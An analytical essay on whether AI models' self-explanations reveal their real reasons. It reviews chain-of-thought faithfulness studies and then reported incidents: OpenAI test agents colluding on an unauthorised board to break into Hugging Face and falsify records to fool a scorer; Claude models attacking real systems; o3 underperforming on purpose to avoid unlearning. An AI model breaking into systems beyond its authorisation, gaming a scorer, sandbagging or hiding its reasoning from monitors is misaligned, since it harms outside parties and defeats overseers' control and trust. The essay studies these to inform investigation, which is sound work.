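These people may still have had reasons. Nisbett and Wilson grant that the students may often have been right that something other than the word pair mattered more, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. And even a shopper who is wrong about why the right-hand pair seemed best may be right that her reason for choosing it was that it seemed best.

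So a language model's false account of itself doesn't prove that it has no reasons either. But there is plenty of other evidence that the shopper acts for reasons. For example, she would return the stockings if they fell apart the next day. A model's fluent explanations of itself aren't enough to show that it acts for reasons too.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The researchers who found the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how it adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths at once. One estimates the total by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other calculates only the last digit, exactly, since 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

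When the researchers then asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The researchers think the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training shaped the two paths because they produced correct totals, whereas the explanation imitates those that people have written. Like the students who said they liked the Tide box, Claude gave a plausible account of how somebody might have reached the answer.

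The model's account of carrying the 1 is false as a description of what happened inside the model. It still justifies the answer well, because carrying the 1 shows why 95 is correct and anyone can check it.

Claude gave this account after it had answered. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can help produce it, so it is more likely to be faithful. But the same researchers found that it isn't always. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal activity matched the steps it wrote down. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, it claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and was apparently guessing. When the user suggested an answer to a problem involving the same cosine, Claude tailored its steps to reach that answer. All three would look like ordinary working to a reader who saw only the text.

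### Hints that go unmentioned

Tracing a model's activity like this takes too much effort for thousands of answers, so researchers often use a simpler test:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to that answer, assume that the hint made the difference.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

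*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results that Chen and others got with this test in 2025. They tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is candid.

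Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One hint, for example, was a claim that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C, and another was a claim that someone had got C from the answer key through unauthorised access. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times on the five kinds of text hint, and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often.

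This large apparent improvement in a year may partly reflect differences between the experiments, because DeepSeek-R1 was tested in both and its rate rose from 39 to 74.8 per cent. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the new judge (another language model) used a broader standard for what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. The percentage therefore depends heavily on the hints and the judge, and is not a fixed property of a model.

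Using a rough keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero, so a customer who saw only that model's final answers would not learn about the hint.

Young writes that the models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement, which implies that they were trying to hide something. The experiment doesn't support that. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply leaves out nearly everything that influenced it.

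*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought may be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. Suppose a professor's opinion, given as a hint, leads a model to examine option C first, and the model finds an argument for C that settles the question. Its chain of thought could describe that argument correctly and omit only why the model looked at C first. A model may also mention a hint that had no effect.

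*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves. One of its objections is that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt, so a single run is weak evidence. Young used a setting that keeps randomness low but ran each question only once without a hint, so a few of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hints.

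### Whether the model writes down its decision

Mentioning a fact is different from deciding to act on it. In its chain of thought, a model might note that the user is conservative and then argue for the conservative side without stating that it will do so because of the user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, therefore looked for a stated intention to tailor the answer. Their measurements are more relevant to intentions than the hint test is.

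In one scenario, the question is about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The model learns the user's politics either from the user's message or from something a tool has retrieved, as when an AI agent searches someone's email. The information is either a summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer the user's views.

All 15 open-weight models tested, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, wrote down the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between tool and message was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that somebody would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. All 11 models that took a separate reading test identified the preference correctly more than 80 per cent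 of the time, so they hadn't simply missed the clues.

These results are a problem for anyone who hopes to learn an agent's purposes from its chain of thought after an incident, because agents get much of their information through tools. But a missing statement is not evidence of a concealed aim. Between 43 and 58 per cent of the answers that Gema and colleagues counted followed the user's preference. Each question had two sides, so some of these answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, in which case the model had no decision to report. In other cases the emails may have influenced the answer without the model deciding anything, as nerves loosened the climber's grip.

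The 2026 results are better than those of 2025, but they don't settle much. Some models acknowledge most of the hints that researchers state openly, while all the models tested acknowledge less of what they pick up indirectly.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

A different test asks whether an explanation is any use for predicting what the model will do, which was also Zerilli's standard for explanations of classifiers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether he has heart disease and explains its judgement. A second model then guesses what the first will answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

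$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

where NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If the second model is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanations and 80 per cent with them, they have provided 10 of the 30 points available, and the score is one third.

Explanations helped for every model, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent. They also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models. Nisbett and Wilson found the opposite with the scene from *Rabbit, Run*, where people who had only imagined reading it described its effect as well as people who had read it.

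Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A more modest interpretation is that a model that has learned to associate age with heart disease will tend to respond to age when it diagnoses and mention age when it explains, even if the explanation doesn't draw on the diagnosis. Either way, the explanation helps with prediction. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five models that used them to make predictions.

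### A word the model didn't choose

To show that a model's report draws on the state it describes, researchers have to change the state and see whether the report changes too. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). One of his experiments concerns whether a model meant to write a word, and it works like this:

1. Ask Claude which word it thinks of when it reads a certain sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall."
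2. Instead of letting it reply, write its reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread".
3. Ask whether it meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude typically answers that it was an accident.
4. Find a pattern for "bread" by recording the model's internal activity just before it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtracting its average activity for other words.
5. Repeat the conversation, but add this pattern to the model's activity while it is processing the sentence, before the word "bread" appears. Claude now accepts the word as intended more often, and may explain why it came to mind.

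Lindsey tried this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. He compared the results with runs in which he added nothing or added the pattern for a different word. He also tried adding the correct pattern at a different time, while the model was reading the question about whether it had meant the word, but this didn't have a similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 responded most strongly, and many other Claude models responded less strongly.

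On one reading, the model checks the word against an earlier state of its own. The text of the conversation was identical with and without the added pattern, so rereading it to judge whether "bread" was a likely reply can't explain why the answer changed. The answer depended on the model's activity before the word appeared. Lindsey calls this grounding, and it is more than Nisbett and Wilson found in the people who chose stockings.

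On the other reading, the experiment shows how easily someone can lead a model to give a false account of itself. Lindsey supplied the word "bread" every time, so when Claude accepted it as intended, it was claiming a word it hadn't produced, as Johansson's participants claimed a face they hadn't chosen. In one example, Claude also made up a reason why bread had come to mind, then backed away from that reason as too bizarre.

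The first reading is right about the part of the reply that says "I meant to say it," because that claim depends on the model's earlier activity. The second is right about the explanation of why the word came to mind, which has no such support. A model could therefore be fairly reliable about whether it meant to do something but unreliable about why.

Even the first part may not report an intention. Lindsey suggests that the model may compare the word with its own earlier prediction of what it would write. Anscombe distinguished predicting that one will go for a run from intending to go, and people can find their own remarks unsurprising without having meant to make them. The distinction is harder to draw for a language model, because it writes words by predicting them. Researchers could learn more by letting Claude choose its own word, removing the pattern for that word from its earlier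 activity, and checking whether it then denies having meant the word.

The ability is also unreliable. In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the right concept about 20 per cent of the time. None of the released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials where he hadn't injected one. In this test, a positive report was therefore some evidence of an injection, but a denial was very weak evidence that there hadn't been one.

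### Good reasons and real ones

Language models do far better on the second question, whether an explanation cites something that counts in favour of the decision. A language model can produce an explanation of why income should matter to a lender, which a SHAP value can't provide. This may be enough for someone who follows Babic and colleagues' recommendation to judge only whether a decision was right. A doctor, for example, can check a model's argument for a diagnosis against her own training and the patient's symptoms, however the model reached that diagnosis.

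Because models are fluent, the quality of an explanation is poor evidence that it is faithful. Similarly, the ministers with shares could have given an excellent speech about child obesity even if their real motive was the shares.

An unflattering explanation can be more informative than a flattering one. Suppose a model is given one of the hints that Young used, that the grading system expects C, and writes that it is choosing C for that reason. Wanting marks would be a good reason to write C even if the model had no good reason to think C was correct. People seldom admit to such reasons when they explain their answers, so the model is less likely to be imitating ordinary explanations. Its explanation still needs checking, because a model can mention a hint that didn't affect it.

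### Whether an explanation binds the model

The third question starts with whether a model's written reasoning guides the answer it accompanies. In Anscombe's example, a shopper buys what is on his list, while a detective following him writes down what he buys, so only the shopper's list affects what goes into the basket. Young describes an experiment in which Lanham and others tested which list a chain of thought resembles. They cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and looked at whether the answers changed. If an answer follows the altered reasoning, the text is guiding it. The extent to which answers followed the reasoning varied considerably from task to task.

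A model's stated resolution seems to be a good predictor of what it does next. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) sorts the chains of thought of three models, including a Claude Sonnet model and DeepSeek-V3, by whether they are faithful to the task, in the everyday sense of doing what the instructions ask. When a model explicitly reasoned towards following the instructions, it almost always followed them. But the resolution and the answer were parts of the same response, and an earlier state of the model could have produced both. To find out whether the resolution influenced the answer, researchers would have to change the resolution, as Lanham and others did.

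A model that acts on the principle it gives in an explanation should also follow that principle in new cases. Mayne and colleagues describe a moral dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the principle still required the car to continue, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, so it sacrificed the four men both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question.

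The two answers show that GPT-5.2 didn't apply its stated principle to both cases. One pair of answers is thin evidence that the model wanted to save the women and hid this behind a principle. Nor does it show that the model would break a principle it had access to, because Mayne and colleagues presented the cases separately and GPT-5.2 couldn't see its first explanation when it answered the second question.

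One of Young's hints comes closer to testing this, although he used it for another purpose. In this hint, the model was told that it had answered the same question in a previous conversation and chosen, say, C. The supposed earlier answer changed the model's choice in 650 of 5,976 runs (about 11 per cent), while the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor did so in 2,034 of the same number (34 per cent). On these figures, models defer to an expert much more readily than to their own earlier answers, which was sensible here because the earlier answer was fictitious and always wrong. When it did sway the models, they acknowledged it only 35.5 per cent of the time, the lowest rate for any hint in the comparison. But the hint gave only an earlier answer, not a reason for it, so it can't show whether a model would act consistently with a reason it had given.

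A direct experiment would need three versions of the same conversation. In the first, the model decides a loan application, gives its reason, and then receives a later application in which that reason points away from the decision it would otherwise make. In the second, it sees only the later application. The third repeats the first, except that the researchers replace the model's stated reason with a different one before it continues. If the model decided the later application differently in the first version than in the second, its explanation would be having some effect on what it did next. The third version would help show what kind of effect. A person would probably object to finding someone else's reason written under her name. If the model followed the substituted reason as readily as its own, the stated reason would be guiding it only as an instruction does.

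## Inferring motives after an incident: the Hugging Face investigation

Nobody had run an experiment like that on the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so investigators had to work out the agents' reasons from records. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, to test how well its models could break into software. About 1,200 of them began communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those took part in a break-in at Hugging Face that lasted several days.

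Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, meaning the program that would decide whether they had passed their test. They rejected the natural first explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of AI, and OpenAI let them examine the agents' messages and transcripts.

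The difference affects how to prevent a repeat. If the agents were trying to get the answers, OpenAI could store them more securely. That would not stop agents that already had the answers and were trying to get them accepted.

### What the agents already had

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and instructions to use that weakness to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it got in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness, so many agents were unintentionally given an impossible task.

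Within hours of the message board's first post, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. An agent seeking only the flag could have submitted it and stopped. The agents kept working instead, and the main attack on Hugging Face began about two days later.

The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that got the flag the wrong way. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to notice. They still needed a way to get the flag accepted, and they hoped that records of other test runs stored at Hugging Face would show how the scorer reached its verdicts.

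The investigators' argument is an informal version of Ward and colleagues' proposed test for intention, which is whether an agent would still act if the outcome were guaranteed. In this case, the agents still acted even though the flag was almost guaranteed.

| What the agents may have wanted | What they had before the attack | What the attack could add |
|---|---|---|
| The flag | A method of producing it for any task | Nothing |
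| A genuine solution | Often none, and many agents thought none existed | A solution, if someone had found one |
| A way to get the flag accepted | None | Information about the scorer |

This is a strong argument against the simplest version of the first explanation, but a weaker one against the idea that the agents wanted genuine solutions, since having a flag doesn't guarantee a genuine solution. An agent could also have had two reasons at once, like the recommender that would still have shown video A if only one of its two rewards had been guaranteed.

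Nobody tested the other half of the argument by telling the agents that the scorer was guaranteed to accept the flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent got its flag, so the agents could have passed at any time by submitting it. If someone had told them this, agents that only wanted to pass should have stopped, and any that carried on must have had some other reason.

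That experiment would be hard to run now. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and the company has since deactivated and encrypted it. The investigators couldn't question it even while they were at OpenAI. The remaining 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, so researchers could at least try the experiment on that model.

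One agent's behaviour came close to a natural version of the experiment. The agent, which had assigned work to hundreds of others, hoped that Hugging Face's computers were also running the programs that the test told agents to break into. When the agents it sent to check found no such connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if it cared about Hugging Face only as a way to pass the test. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have used up its budget.

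### Why beliefs and goals have to be settled together

The argument depends on what the agents expected the scorer to do, because the same actions suggest different goals depending on what the agents believed. If they had known that a flag was enough to pass, the attack would not have helped their results, and an investigator would have to look for a different goal, such as getting into other people's computers for its own sake.

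*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes this problem for researchers who want to build a tool to detect deception by AI systems. To test it, they need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The label depends on what the system believed and what it was trying to achieve. Someone who knows either the belief or the goal can often infer the other from the system's behaviour, but nobody can infer both from that behaviour alone.

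In the Hugging Face case, there is separate evidence that the agents believed the scorer would check their methods. They wrote this in their chains of thought and told one another so on the board. They also sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, which would make no sense if they thought a flag was all anyone needed. Those warnings had nothing to do with Hugging Face. So the investigators had good grounds for treating the belief as settled and inferring the goal from it.

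The goal they inferred, getting a flag accepted, is fairly modest. It amounts to wanting to pass the test, and nearly everything on the board fits that. It is harder to explain why passing mattered enough for agents to break into another company's computers.

### Counts, quotations and interpretations

The report contains several kinds of claim that a reader could easily treat as equally solid.

| Claim | What kind of claim it is | What it rests on |
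|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | A count | A model's classification of about 1,300 transcripts |
| 97 of 100 agents were interested in the scorer | A count of interpretations | Labels that a model assigned |
| "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue" | Quoted reasoning | One agent's chain of thought |
| Agents knew the attack was outside their task | An interpretation | Similar remarks in a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts |
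| Agents had a general inclination to help their peers | An interpretation | Many examples of sharing and of risky favours |

The figure of 97 looks like the best evidence for the revised account, and it requires the most careful interpretation. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label every motive each one expressed. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, 66 in gaining access or resources that others could share, and 44 in exploring whatever turned up. When the model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

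Wijk and colleagues say they had no time to check these labels carefully and the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent looking for another agent's records might have wanted to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had judged it. The sample also leaves out the agents that started the attack. By the busiest hour the board was full of messages about Hugging Face, and agents that joined later may have had different reasons from the first ones.

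We can fairly conclude that most of these agents were interested in the scorer, but it is less certain that this was each one's main motive. The investigators add that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined it broadly hoping to find something interesting. On Bratman's account, planners choose means because they see how those means lead to their end, and an agent with only a vague hope does this badly or not at all.

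### Whether the agents wanted to help one another

The claim that agents were generally inclined to help their peers goes furthest beyond the records, though it has a good deal of support. Agents posted discoveries they had no further use for, and some passed on their notes as their own runs ended. The investigators saw hardly any explicit trading of favours and didn't notice agents leaving the shared work to others while they pursued their own tasks.

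Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. One had promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. When another agent pressed it to keep its word, it wrote that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead. This resembles Peters's description of people who feel they have to live up to what they have said. But the other agent had also argued that the volunteer had nothing to lose and that the results would help hundreds of others, so the promise may not have been what changed its mind.

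Many volunteers thought they were already poisoned and would fail whatever they did. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." But the agent that had first suggested one of these risky experiments called off its own attempt, because it judged that what the others would learn wasn't worth the risk to its task. These agents helped when they had little to lose, so the word "sacrifice" overstates their willingness to help.

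The agents may also have been following orders. The model labelled 25 of the 100 agents as having joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them the work, and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. "We should obey collective", one volunteer wrote. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, which could explain much of this behaviour even if they didn't care whether the others succeeded.

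"Inclination" is therefore a reasonable word if it means that agents on the board tended to help. It doesn't identify a motive, because an agent might help out of goodwill, obedience or habit. To distinguish these, researchers could give an agent a useful discovery and an easy way to share it, without anyone asking it to. If it shared the discovery, obedience would be a poor explanation. If it kept sharing after learning that the others had all finished their tasks, goodwill would be a poor explanation too.

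### What the investigators had to work with

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI didn't pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report and allowed them to publish only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. They paraphrased the rest and marked where they weren't sure what an agent had meant, so some of what looks like quoted reasoning is their interpretation.

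The records seem to be nearly complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and traced 99 of them to agents whose transcripts they had. They estimate that they saw a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board during the days they examined.

The length of the transcripts was the bigger problem. Many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised something malicious as harmless, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators were trying to find the agents' motives, and a model that adopts an agent's point of view will tend to report the motives the agent claims to have.

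Copies of the same model had also taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making mistakes but never noticed it lying, and they say they aren't confident they would have noticed.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsified passages were all small and obvious experiments, though the researchers can't rule out subtler cases. The agents falsified the record of their actions, so this probably did little damage to the evidence about their reasoning.

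### Whom the false records were for

A person who falsifies a record usually wants to mislead whoever reads it. Here, the intended target might have been the automatic scorer or the people at OpenAI, and an attempt to deceive the people would be much more alarming. At least 20 per cent of the agents showed clear interest in altering their records. In the cases the investigators saw, these agents always gave fooling the scorer as their reason. A search for agents trying to deceive humans found only a few weak examples, mostly aimed at Hugging Face and other outsiders.

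The agents also stated their plans openly in their chains of thought, which would have been strange if they had meant to hide those plans from human investigators. This fits the idea that they were thinking only of the scorer.

This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, though, because a scorer that could read the full transcript could have read the reasoning too. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned in training that scorers don't read their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought. If so, the agents' openness would be a habit, and weaker evidence that they had nothing to hide from people.

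The agents didn't go to people for help, either. Between three and six briefly considered alerting a human to what was going on, but none did. One agent said this was because reporting the problem wasn't its task.

### Persistence, habit, role-play and confusion

"They wanted to understand the scorer" explains the attack, but not why they wanted to understand it. There could be several reasons, and more than one may be true.

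The agents may simply have been persistent. They couldn't do their task as instructed, so they kept trying whatever might work. OpenAI's name for the main model supports this explanation. If it is right, we would expect the agents to have stopped once they had passed, or once someone offered them an acceptable way to give up, which nobody did during the test.

Or training may have rewarded habits that the agents repeated whether or not they were useful. OpenAI's agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since May. An agent that looks for loopholes because they have worked before is like the CoinRun program that kept running to the end of the level after the coin had moved. Giving agents a task that they can easily do honestly would distinguish the two explanations, because persistent agents would do the task, while agents with the habit would look for the board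 anyway.

The agents' language suggests role-play. They wrote about a "collective" and a "swarm", and one asked another to accept "permadeath", a video game term for a death that can't be undone. A model trained on a great deal of science fiction may have continued a story about machines joining forces. Researchers could test this by giving new agents the same information in the style of an office memo. If far fewer joined in, that would be evidence that the story influenced the original agents' behavior.

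Confusion is the most reassuring explanation, but it is only partly correct. The agents were wrong about the scorer, but they don't seem to have been wrong about what they were allowed to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another decided that the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. An agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private data set, and accepted a second agent's refusal on the grounds that this would be manipulating a real person. The agents drew odd distinctions between right and wrong conduct, but thoroughly confused agents couldn't have drawn them.

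### The dispute over o3

In a much simpler case, researchers had already argued about whether a model was acting on a motive or was confused. Before a test that included arithmetic, OpenAI's model o3 read in the documentation that if it scored above 50 per cent on arithmetic, the developers wouldn't deploy it and would make it unlearn the subject. It sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) concluded that o3 was at least partly trying to avoid those consequences.

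Other researchers suspected a misunderstanding. The user's message opened by saying that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, so o3 might have taken the warning about high scores as a hint to score low. The researchers built a similar test and removed that opening sentence, along with other details that might confuse a model. o3 stopped underperforming, even though they hadn't told it to do its best. It also stopped when they left the warning in place and added a note that the developers hadn't meant models to see it.

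One of the original researchers replied that a confused model should underperform regardless of the penalty for a high score, whereas o3 did so only when the penalty concerned its deployment or knowledge. The critics answered that only those penalties clashed with the opening sentence. The researcher then presented results from versions without that sentence. In many of them, o3 still underperformed when the penalty concerned its deployment or knowledge, but not significantly when the consequence was unrelated. The critics accepted that this met their objection. They had already conceded that they had worded their conclusion too strongly.

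The original researchers have the stronger argument, for the limited claim they were making. They changed what o3 stood to lose and kept the rest of the prompt the same, which bears directly on motive. The critics' changes were reasonable, but a change can make bad behaviour disappear for several reasons. Explaining that models weren't meant to see the warning might clear up a confusion, or it might make a model with a real motive more careful.

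Anyone who tries to repeat the Hugging Face case faces the same problem. If researchers told a new set of agents that the scorer ignored their methods, and the agents stopped attacking, they might have stopped because the attack was no longer useful or because an official message reminded them that people were watching. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need a comparison group that received an equally official message about something irrelevant, such as the length of the test.

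### How Anthropic revised its own account

Anthropic did run experiments of this kind after four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems. In each case, the model was doing a security exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. In July 2026, the company explained that in the first three incidents Claude had apparently mistaken the real targets for part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation and regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

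The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the incident, one piece at a time, and they judged 79 per cent of it to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1 per cent of it as coming from real systems.

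The company then reran the model from just before it committed to its plan, this time making the surroundings look more obviously real. The share of runs in which the model remarked that its target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent, but it acted against outside systems in about 45 per cent of runs with or without the change. If the model had thought the plan acceptable because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it hold back more often.

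But a model can suspect that something is real without being sure, and certainty did change this model's behaviour. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the target was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic describes its behaviour as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness, which seems right. Both terms describe how the model pursued the task it already had, not a motive, and the company found no sign of any goal beyond that task.

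Other experiments support the persistence explanation. A reminder to leave other systems alone made Mythos 5 stop in 90 per cent of runs if it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. In another incident, a research model attacked strangers' systems after its assigned target had shut down. Anthropic reran the scenario with an instruction saying the model could end a broken task without penalty, and the model gave up every time, within four steps of finding the target gone. Nobody has published a similar test of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though it would be one of the most useful to run.

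Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Three Claude models therefore did similar things but made different mistakes. The agents at OpenAI were based on two models, and the published figures on the agents' motives don't separate the two.

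Anthropic also looked in its training for the origins of the biased reasoning. It found examples in training transcripts, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that training wasn't directly rewarding them. More training aimed at good conduct reduced the problem on a separate test, although the company found no single root cause. This shows that developers can make a behaviour rarer before they understand why it arose.

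Experiments on edited transcripts also have weaknesses. Anthropic reran the models from partway through, with much of the bad behaviour already in the transcript, and used other models to classify most of the results. Its automatic monitors had the same problem as METR's reader. One type, which reads chains of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation misled the monitor too.

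### The questions METR wanted to ask

METR had already proposed questions for outsiders to investigate when an AI agent misbehaves. They cover the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, and whether the agents hid what they did. The OpenAI investigation addressed most of these questions, but not whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

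Those three are the most relevant to motive. If the same agents also look for loopholes in tasks they could do honestly, that suggests a habit. If they would stop short of serious harm, then passing the test matters to them only up to a point. The veto on emailing a stranger suggests that some of them did have limits. Training records could show whether agents had been rewarded for helping one another, which would help in deciding what to call their "altruism".

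METR's agreement to investigate the Anthropic incidents is broader. It runs for an initial eight weeks, can be extended, and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Investigators will need such transcripts to tell whether a model did something for a reason on one occasion or does it all the time.

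## What the law asks for when it asks for reasons or intent

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could leave the question of motive open when their evidence ran out, but lenders and courts often have to give an answer. Many countries require lenders to tell applicants why they were refused a loan, and in other disputes a court has to decide what someone knew or intended before it can hold that person liable. A lender can often state the reasons for a decision without mentioning anyone's state of mind, but a court that looks for intent has to find someone who had it, because intent is a state of mind.

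### What an American lender has to disclose

If the woman had applied in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would have entitled her to specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to give the "principal reason(s)", and saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, collected the details in its guidance on algorithms, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The lender has to name factors that its system actually scored, and it can't leave out a principal one. If the age of her car lowered her score, the letter has to mention the car, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

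In Regulation B, a "reason" means a cause of the lender's decision. A lender whose program marked an applicant down for the age of her car can't comply by citing her low income, even though low income is a better ground for refusing a loan. The lender also doesn't have to disclose its motives, such as pleasing its investors.

Knowing the causes of a decision is enough for most of what Congress wanted. The CFPB explained that the duty is supposed to discourage discrimination, help people improve their credit, and let them correct mistakes. If someone mistyped the woman's income, she is much more likely to find the error once she knows that the figure counted against her.

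The CFPB's guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), also concluded that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. The bureau withdrew the circular in May 2025, so lenders can no longer point to the bureau's view of algorithms. They still have to give accurate reasons, because the withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B. The regulation's official interpretations require lenders to name the factors actually scored, and neither they nor the regulation exempt complex models.

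### From scores to reason codes

Lenders usually meet this duty with reason codes, which are short standard phrases that each stand for a factor. A lender that uses SHAP might produce them like this:

1. Calculate how much each feature contributed to the applicant's score, compared with a baseline.
2. Discard the features that helped her.
3. Add up the contributions of closely related features, such as several measures of debt.
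4. Rank what is left and keep the largest few. The official interpretations advise that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant.
5. Replace each factor with a phrase, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", which appears on the regulation's sample form.

The baseline matters here as much as it does for any other attribution. For credit scores, the official interpretations accept at least two. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose her points were as follows:

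| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 20 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Debt | 12 | 16 | 4 | 28 | 16 |

The main reason the lender refused her is income by the first method and debt by the second. If the letter has room for both, the lender will list both. But if the lender scores thirty factors and lists only four, the choice of baseline can determine which ones she is told about.

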